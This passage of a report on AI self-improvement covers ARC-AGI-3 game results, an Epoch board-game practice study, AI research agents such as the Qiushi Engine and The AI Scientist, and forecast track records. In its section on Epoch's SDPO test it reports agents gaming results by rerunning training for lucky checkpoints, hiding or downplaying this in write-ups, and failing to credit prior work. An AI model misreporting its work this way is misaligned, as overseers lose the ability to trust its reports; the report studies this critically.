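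The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because all of them work under the same conditions. It also tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. The adapter shows what the model can do with the memory it normally has. It is fairer for comparisons with people, because the people in the San Francisco tests could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

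According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that standard because they contain nothing about the games.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, in which a language model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan. AutoTavern did this on a larger scale when it built a simulator of Hearthstone Battlegrounds. Schema scored about 99% with models that did poorly in the standard harness, but only on the public games, and it reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score.

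### How unfamiliar the games still are

A more serious doubt about the rise in scores is that AI companies may have trained their models on similar games. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unusual way.

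Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same kind. Greg Kamradt, who worked on ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. Ning later agreed that the model had improved more broadly, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3.

The foundation worries about this because it believes something similar happened to its two earlier tests. Those tests used static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. A company can have a model invent thousands of such puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, much as Absolute Zero does with programming exercises. The foundation once gave Gemini 3 a puzzle without naming the test or explaining which number stood for which colour, and the model still used the right colours.

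Astra had not seen the semi-private games and had to work out their rules, so its results would still be genuine if it had trained on similar games. But such training would make them weaker evidence about environments that no company has trained for, because a model that practises on enough invented puzzle games may become excellent at learning puzzle games without becoming as good at learning other environments.

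### What Astra learned within a game

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence that the model was not just trying everything. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from machines even once machines could finish the games. Instead, once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better.

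Astra's notes suggest how it does this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make in which order. When the researchers also let it run code, it wrote a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and then modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

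However, this comparison is with a typical successful player, not the best one. ARC Prize recruited members of the public without looking for puzzle experience, and the baseline for the hardest levels may come from only two or three people. For this report's question, a fairer comparison would be with an expert puzzle gamer seeing the games for the first time. Astra's lead over the median is so large that it might well beat such a player, but the published comparison doesn't test that.

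Action counts also leave out monetary cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human participants cost about $13 per attempt. Even if fewer than half of those attempts succeeded, people still cost about a tenth as much.

### The 2026 competition

The foundation's annual competition requires systems to run offline on limited hardware, which rules out the commercial models. The foundation announced the results on 4 December. The research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, Faisal reports, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. On ARC-AGI-2, an older test with static puzzles, four teams passed 85%. Fields Model scored the highest, with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

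*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry whose learning is easy to follow. The agent tests a guess about a game's rules with a short batch of moves. It then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts into files that it can still read after its context fills up. Its weights are never trained on the test games, so everything it learns about them is in the files and the current context. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, running an open-weight language model on a single graphics card for nine hours.

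Frieder attributes the agent's score to many small design and training choices rather than any single idea. Unlike Astra, this agent had engineers who knew the format and built the system for it. Its score is therefore weaker evidence of how well an agent copes with an environment that nobody prepared it for, but it shows that a cheap system with downloadable weights can get most of the way.

### Thirty games without improvement

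An agent can solve a puzzle in a few dozen moves and still fail to improve over many hours. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether AI improves with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch chose the game because few people know it, it can be played entirely in text, and it rewards both long-term strategy and careful play each turn.

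The models received the rulebook, a list of all the cards and a map. They played the opening of the game 10 or 30 times. A person takes two to four hours for each playthrough. Epoch told the models that only the last 20% of their playthroughs would count, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. A model with 30 playthroughs had 24 for practice.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher. All remained far below the expert baseline of 20 out of 21 objectives.

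That baseline is rough because it rests on one experienced player's recollection of a nearly perfect game. Mastering Earthborne Rangers can take people dozens of playthroughs, so the models couldn't reasonably be expected to reach 20 after 24 practice games. But a beginner should improve fastest at the start, and the models' scores were flat from the beginning. Epoch guesses that a new human player would complete between 0 and 8 objectives in their first game, but it gives no figures for how quickly people improve.

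One easily measured weakness in the models' tactics was that they took too much fatigue. Enemies and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Fatigue therefore reduces the player's health, time and resources at once. An expert deals with threats before pursuing objectives, but the models often rushed ahead.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
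|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models played half as many rounds as the expert, too few to complete most objectives even if they had pursued them well. They kept running out of cards early and did not learn to avoid it over thirty games.

The models also explored too little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Grouping decks by their main choices gives 32 types. Practice games didn't count, so it made sense to try many types, but the models used their favourite type in at least half of their practice games, and in some cases in all of them. More recent models were, if anything, worse at this. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent its last four practice games ending each day as fast as it could, to reach the games that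 counted.

### Would better notes have helped?

A model might fail to learn because it writes bad notes or because it can't use good ones. To test these explanations, Epoch AI gave the models a guide with all the strategic and tactical advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggests they had trouble both finding good advice and applying it.

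Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions, which helped more. That makes the diagnosis less bleak, since the models can evidently play better when told exactly what to do. But it isn't much evidence of learning, because the instructions replace the judgement that practice was supposed to develop.

The harness may partly explain the weak results, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch mostly used a simple one, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. But a few informal trials with code execution, and with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, did not improve results significantly. Epoch concludes that the models remain limited by what they were trained on, and that training on similar games would probably help.

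### Quick learning and lasting skill

The contrast between the results on the two benchmarks may be between older and newer models rather than between short and long games. The three models in Epoch's July report came before GPT-6 Astra, and the same generation was also bad at short games, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The results therefore don't establish that AI learns short games quickly but can't accumulate skill.

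There are still good reasons to expect long games to be harder. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one well-chosen test can settle a question about the rules. The player also learns that it has completed each level before the next one begins. In Earthborne Rangers, the models had the rules from the start and needed judgement instead. A low score after several hours could come from a weak deck, a reckless early choice or an unlucky order of cards, and one playthrough isn't enough to tell which. GPT-6 Astra had the same difficulty in Hearthstone Battlegrounds, where it knew what the cards did but often chose the wrong move.

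Language models can sometimes learn from repeated experience. GPT-5.6 Sol improved at chess in experiments by Singh and colleagues, where it could keep tools and notes between rounds. But chess has a clear result and models are trained on a great deal of writing about it, so the notes may have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure lasting improvement. Astra learns each game in its context while its weights stay the same, and its score doesn't depend on whether playing one game makes it better at the next. Ren and colleagues count only durable changes as self-improvement, so by their definition even a perfect score would not make Astra a self-improving agent. Astra has shown that it can learn a small, closed world faster than most people. There is much less evidence that an agent can keep getting better at a large one through its own experience, and most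 of it comes from systems with a simulator or an automatic scorer.

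## Research questions with no automatic scorer

Most scientific research has neither a simulator nor an automatic scorer. No program can determine whether a question was worth asking, or whether the answer is both new and correct. AI agents can now do most of the engineering in a machine-learning project, and some have reported new findings in the natural sciences. But when experts judged agents' papers by the standards of a leading conference, the papers fell well short. There is also little evidence that finishing one project makes an agent better at the next.

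### What happens to the loop

In the record-breaking mathematics searches, people supplied the problem and the scorer. In open-ended research, an agent has to decide what evidence would answer the question and recognise when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents can't learn to make these decisions just by raising a score step by step.

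Feedback is also scarce. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. AlphaEvolve makes thousands of attempts at a single problem, but an agent that wrote one paper a week, with an expert reviewing each one, would get about 50 verdicts a year. Each verdict would cover hundreds of decisions, so a rejection might not show which ones to change.

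Expert verdicts are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that, based on those results, a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepts. A loop that kept whatever reviewers liked would therefore keep many papers that were accepted by chance.

### Inventing a training method

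*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention they had never seen. SDPO is a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method as a baseline, but no internet access. Each had to develop a new technique that beat the baseline, which meant finding an idea, implementing it, analysing the results and deciding what to try next. Epoch compared their gains over the baseline with SDPO's.

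On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from repeated runs rather than the method. After adjusting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%, and even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

The test had an automatic measurement, but it did not show whether a gain came from a new idea. When the agents stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones, the same winner's curse that affected AutoTavern. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both also described at length mechanisms that had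 little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had used. A person therefore had to check every result.

Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they can invent methods. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't credit SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Fable 5 did not match the paper's score even when Epoch gave it the paper's text, so the agents had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

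The comparison is harsh in that Epoch chose a human invention that had worked, while many researchers who try to beat a strong baseline presumably fail and never publish. Giving several human teams the same task and budget would show how hard the task is. Fable 5's score may also understate what Anthropic's technology could do, because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Neither point excuses the misleading write-ups.

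### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used human reviewers instead of an automatic scorer. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' work as conference submissions. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the agents could not look up the answers.

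One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected an agent to get stuck in errors. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

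The reviewers rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

Their main complaint was poor judgement. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

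The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers recognised some of their own early approaches among them. The agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never started over, although it had about 110 hours left. Both projects ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent.

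Criticism from other AI systems did not fix the papers. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress if it served as the scorer in reinforcement learning. Their experiment can't show whether such a reviewer exists, because both papers in it were bad and a program that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A useful test would mix strong and weak papers and check whether the AI reviewer could tell them apart.

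They also tried a small form of self-improvement by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs from pilot runs and asking it to rewrite the harness. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems. AIDE² could test each rewrite of its research agent against private scores on many tasks, but properly testing one rewrite of this harness would have taken six days of computing and a careful review by an expert.

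Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had inflated its results in Epoch's test, honestly reported a negative finding when Kirgis and colleagues ran it on the second question. One run is weak evidence, but the difference makes sense because Epoch's test, unlike this one, gave the model a number it could raise by repeating runs.

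Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, they published the reviews and logs, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways with a different harness. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure, so a test from the summer may already understate what agents can do.

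### The AI Scientist and peer review

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers, automates a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not know which papers came from an AI. One manuscript scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

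Sakana AI describes this as the first fully AI-generated paper to pass "a rigorous human peer-review process". That is generous, because workshops accept work that the main conference would reject, and none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. The paper that passed reported that a particular technique had failed to improve how neural networks learn. Negative results can be useful, but this one did not surpass anything people had built.

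In March 2026, *Nature* published an article about the whole AI Scientist system. Its reviewers judged the developers' account of how the system works and performs. According to an editorial in The Point, the journal's editors were interested in how the AI had done the work, not in what it had found. Publication in *Nature* therefore doesn't mean that the AI produced research of *Nature*'s standard.

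One acceptance also says little about reliability. If each paper had only a 20% chance, the probability of at least one success in three would be

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

Sakana's result is easier to interpret than most because the number of submissions is public. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer could submit many cheaply produced papers and announce only the successes.

The AI Scientist is not yet a self-improving researcher either. Jeff Clune, one of its developers, says in UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) that with further work, each discovery "could build on the system's own prior discoveries".

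### Kosmos, Co-Scientist and a disputed discovery

In the natural sciences, a finding has to agree with the physical world as well as satisfy reviewers. Some AI systems, such as Kosmos from the company Edison Scientific, leave the physical work to people. People give Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective. According to *Kosmos* (2025), the system then repeats a cycle of data analysis, literature search and hypothesis generation, and writes up what it finds.

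Edison Scientific reports seven discoveries by Kosmos. In three of them, Kosmos independently reproduced findings that human scientists had already made, which makes these three the easiest to trust but also means they can't show that Kosmos surpasses human scientists. Edison Scientific presents the other four as new. Kosmos links every conclusion to the code or the passage in the literature behind it, which makes errors easier to find but does not replace a new experiment.

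Kosmos also keeps what Edison Scientific calls a world model, which it updates as evidence comes in so that later steps of an investigation can build on earlier ones. Updating this model would count as lasting self-improvement only if it also made Kosmos better at the next investigation.

Google's Co-Scientist refines hypotheses through repeated rounds of reasoning but does not perform or analyse experiments. Laboratory scientists have to test its proposals, so any resulting discovery also depends on their work. More rounds of reasoning may produce a better-argued hypothesis without making it more likely to be true, because the system receives no new laboratory evidence between rounds.

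Scientists may also disagree about whether a finding is important enough to count as a discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. Some biologists replied that finding the pattern was routine work. According to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), other critics object to crediting an AI system at all, arguing that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools.

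### The Qiushi Engine's optical experiment

The Qiushi Engine, from Zhejiang University in China, directly controlled a physical experiment. In *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected it to a laser, a device that shapes the beam, a diffuser that scatters it and cameras that record the result. Different agents plan the research, develop methods, run experiments and criticise the evidence. After each step, the agent that carried it out records what it tried, what it found and what remains uncertain.

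The researchers gave the engine only a broad theme, optical computing for AI. Over 206 steps and about 21.5 hours, it developed four research directions. In the last 44 steps, it refined one of them, which the team calls optical bilinear interaction.

The idea is to let light compare two inputs. Suppose two beams carry the inputs as light fields $E_1$ and $E_2$. A camera records the intensity of their combination, and with a phase shift $\varphi$ between the beams, that intensity is

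$$I_\varphi = |E_1|^2 + |E_2|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}\left(e^{i\varphi}E_1^{*}E_2\right)$$

The first two terms each depend on one input, and the last depends on both. Subtracting the measurement at $\varphi = \pi$ from the one at $\varphi = 0$ cancels the first two terms and leaves $4\,\mathrm{Re}(E_1^{*}E_2)$. Two further measurements give the imaginary part. Language models use a similar operation, attention, which multiplies representations of two words to set how strongly one affects the other.

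The engine tested the idea in two experiments. One used XOR, a rule that is true only when two inputs differ. The measured interaction could identify when they differed, which no weighted sum of the separate inputs can do. The other experiment used eight words. The interaction preserved both the identity of each pair and whether its words belonged to the same category, while each of two simpler methods lost some of this information.

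Yang, Chen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this is the first time an AI system has autonomously proposed and experimentally validated a previously unreported physical mechanism. The experiment is impressive, but "mechanism" may suggest more than the engine found. Interference between light beams is textbook physics, and the paper cites earlier optical networks that multiply signals with light detectors. The new element is the use of interference together with a scattering material to compare pairs of inputs. The team reports no replication by another laboratory. They suggest the method could lead to fast, efficient hardware, but they did not compare it experimentally with the best optical computers that people have designed.

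People built the apparatus and chose the theme. The team told China Daily that people also remain responsible for reviewing the evidence and validating the conclusions (*Zhejiang University unveils Qiushi Engine*, 2026). In an earlier study, which reproduced a published experiment on focusing light, the engine's own reviewing agent concluded that the data did not support a stronger claim about reconstructing images. A follow-up experiment confirmed this limit.

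The engine can also turn completed studies into notes for later ones. Its second study, a test of a theory about the coherence of light, used experience from the first. This is closer to a self-improving researcher than anything reported for Kosmos or the AI Scientist. Measuring the benefit would require rerunning the later studies without the notes.

### Can more of research have an automatic score?

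Optimists can reply that mathematics also depended on human judges until proof checkers took over much of the judging. The same might happen in other fields as researchers turn more of science into tasks that can be scored by tests, simulators or robot laboratories.

AI research is the easiest place to start. OpenRSI, a new benchmark project, turns the development of real AI models into tasks with fixed scorers and compares agents' results with those of the human recipes they started from. One planned task would use 18,432 GPU-hours per run, compared with 12 hours on one chip in RSI Bench. Using scores of this kind, *DeepScientist* generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100 over month-long projects, kept a memory of its findings, and surpassed methods that people had designed.

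The clearest evidence that the Qiushi Engine can build on its own research also comes from a task with automatic scoring. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it in BabyLM, a competition to train language models on little text, in a category with a limit of ten million words. The engine first built a model that scored 42.02, compared with 41.80 for the best outside entry. It then studied when a model learns to use earlier parts of a text instead of guessing from nearby words. In the last stage, it applied these findings by hiding more of the nearby clues, and the score rose to 42.25.

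Two models trained this way did better than ordinary further training from the same starting point, so the new method probably helped. But the gain was only 0.23 points, and it was in the model rather than the engine. Yang, Zhu and colleagues call the whole process recursive self-improvement of research. Supporting that claim would require showing that an engine does worse when it starts the last stage without the earlier findings.

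A detailed checklist can measure success when no single number does. *AstaBench* uses checklists to grade complete research projects, and *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports that the engine scored 0.816, compared with 0.655 for the next-best system. However, the engine met every requirement on only 4 of 40 tasks, and its developers acknowledge that novelty needs separate evaluation. The engine also led ResearchClawBench, which compares agents' research with published papers, but Victoria Bela reports in *Chinese AI agent Qiushi Engine outperforms Anthropic’s Claude Code in autonomous research* that it could not yet reliably make new discoveries.

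Robot laboratories can let AI agents test their ideas with physical experiments. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that an updated version of the robot scientist Eve, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with little human help. Yeast grows quickly and is cheap to study, but a robot can't shorten a clinical trial that needs years to show whether a treatment works.

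Simulators can avoid some of that delay, but only if they are accurate. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter about AI research, describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made simulators unreliable. Only a couple of the strongest models worked around this, by checking where the simulator was accurate and relying on it less elsewhere. In biology, those checks would often require the slow experiments that the simulator was meant to replace.

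The optimists are therefore right about much of the work inside a project. Agents can improve a known measure, and a robot or an optical bench can test a clearly stated hypothesis. But even though Epoch's test had a precise score, people still had to find out where the gains came from. In the Qiushi Engine's optical study, the camera could show that the interaction existed but not that it was new or worth studying. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had hundreds of measurements but needed better judgement about which ones mattered.

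Partial automation could still speed up science a great deal. Suppose engineering takes 80% of a project and judgement takes the other 20%. If agents make the engineering ten times faster and judgement still takes as long as before, the project needs 8% + 20% = 28% of the original time, making it about 3.6 times faster. Judgement then takes up 71% of the shortened project, and even instant engineering could not make the project more than five times faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* makes a similar point about OpenAI's own research, where the tasks hardest to automate could limit progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

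## Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 and the record of earlier ones

Some forecasters expect AI to take over both the engineering and the judgement in AI research, perhaps as early as 2027. Most recent forecasts about AI were too cautious, which is a reason to take this one seriously. But the biggest surprises came on tasks with automatic scores, and there is no automatic score for choosing a research direction.

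### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The State of AI Report, which made the 2023 forecast about self-improving agents, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018. It counts 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 partials, which were right in direction but failed a specific condition. Its success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% giving each partial half credit.

$$\frac{33}{69} \approx 48\%, \qquad \frac{33 + 13/2}{69} \approx 57\%$$

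These rates are better than they sound, because many of the predicted events were unlikely in any given year. The latest ten predictions, from 2025, did worse than usual, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses, or 45% if partial hits count as half.

The publishers have not graded their forecasts consistently. In 2021, they predicted that agents trained with a newer type of neural network would "surpass human performance in large and rich game environments", and they graded this a hit because two systems "make progress in this direction". In 2023, they made a very similar forecast about self-improving agents, which they graded a miss even though they again saw promising work. Another hit from 2021 was the prediction that a small image-recognition model would match a record with ten times fewer parameters, but the model they cited had about five times fewer and fell slightly short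 of the record. Regrading both hits as partials would lower the two rates to 45% and 56%.

The 2025 prediction closest to this report's subject was that open-ended agents would "make a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end", from hypothesis to paper. The grade depended on the word "meaningful", and State of AI Report marked the prediction partial because experts did not broadly agree on the significance of the discoveries from Edison Scientific, the Qiushi Engine and Co-Scientist. A year earlier, it had predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept an AI-generated paper. That prediction was easy to grade and came true, but a workshop acceptance is a much smaller achievement than a meaningful discovery.

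The publishers say that their failed forecasts have more often been too early than wrong about the direction of change. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training one model within a year, but it took longer than that. A deadline at the end of 2028 therefore gives a forecast a better chance of coming true than the usual twelve months.

### Most forecasters expected too little

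Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

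| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

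The task lengths come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and are the times the tasks take a person. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was even further off.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years early. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

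Todd identifies two mistakes behind the slow forecasts. Todd assumed that the faster progress of 2024 would slow about halfway back to the older trend, but it didn't. Todd also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same rate of improvement later takes it from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Todd's median forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

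Company leaders were the main group to expect too much. Todd suggests that advances they predicted six months ahead typically took six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record, with only one of five settled predictions correct. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site collects the loudest predictions, so its sample favours misses.

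AI forecasters are not yet a clearly better alternative. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. The professionals still took the top four individual places.

### Ten predictions for 2026, including games

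Todd's comparisons rely heavily on benchmarks that a program can score. Planned Obsolescence (2026), in a review cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, covers a wider range of tasks. In each of five areas, its January forecasts gave AI an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing a harder one. The table shows the status of each task on 13 August.

| Area | 80% chance | Status | 20% chance | Status |
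|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | not done |
| Logistics | plan a child's birthday party | unclear | plan a wedding for 100 guests | far off |
| Video | a coherent four-minute film | close | a ten-minute film of festival standard | not done |
| Designing games | a simple two-hour story game | probably done | a game as good as an acclaimed one | not done |
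| Mathematics | the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | done | a paper fit for a top journal | arguably done |

The author concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. The table supports only a mild version of this claim. If the original probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by 31 December, and four were done by mid-August, counting generously. The author also points out that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

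Pokémon results show how quickly AI agents have improved at games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and a Claude Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. In Slay the Spire 2, by contrast, agents with a harness built for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a setting two levels higher. GPT-6 Astra has since done much better but still wins far less often than top players at the hardest setting.

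### The forecasts now open

The State of AI Report will grade two relevant predictions in 2027. One is that an agent "halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer ..." without a model upgrade. The other is that an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda "beats human-led model research on equal time and compute".

The first forecast is a good test of self-improvement because it rules out the usual explanation for progress, a better model. But it doesn't specify the starting failure rate, the number of tasks or the amount of human help. If an agent's true failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, a study needs about 200 tasks before the month and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the rate falls from 4% to 2%, it needs more than 1,100 each time. With 20 tasks, chance alone could easily halve the measured rate.

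Human help matters just as much. The tax system that OpenAI and Thrive built already nearly meets the forecast's conditions, but engineers reviewed its changes and accountants supplied the corrections. The forecast also doesn't require the agent to be good, since an agent that failed on 80% of projects could halve its failure rate and still do worse than most professionals.

The second prediction requires a direct comparison with people and includes a fair rule about resources. It is hard to meet because "human-led" research can use AI too. The weak-to-strong agents far outscored two researchers but would not qualify, because people chose their problem and the agents worked many more hours. Whoever runs the contest will have to decide how good the human team must be and who judges which research agenda is better.

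Other forecasters predict when AI will replace human researchers altogether. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones. The first, an Automated Coder, is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI.

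In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. By then the forecasters had begun to extrapolate $u - 1$, where $u$ is how fast software engineers work with AI as a multiple of their speed without it. If $u$ is 1.5 today, successive doublings of $u - 1$ raise $u$ to 2, 3 and then 5.

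Then, in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts to much earlier dates. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026), a METR note based on a model with only eight parameters, is among the later forecasts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

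| Forecaster | When made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Kwa | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | about 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | median of mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

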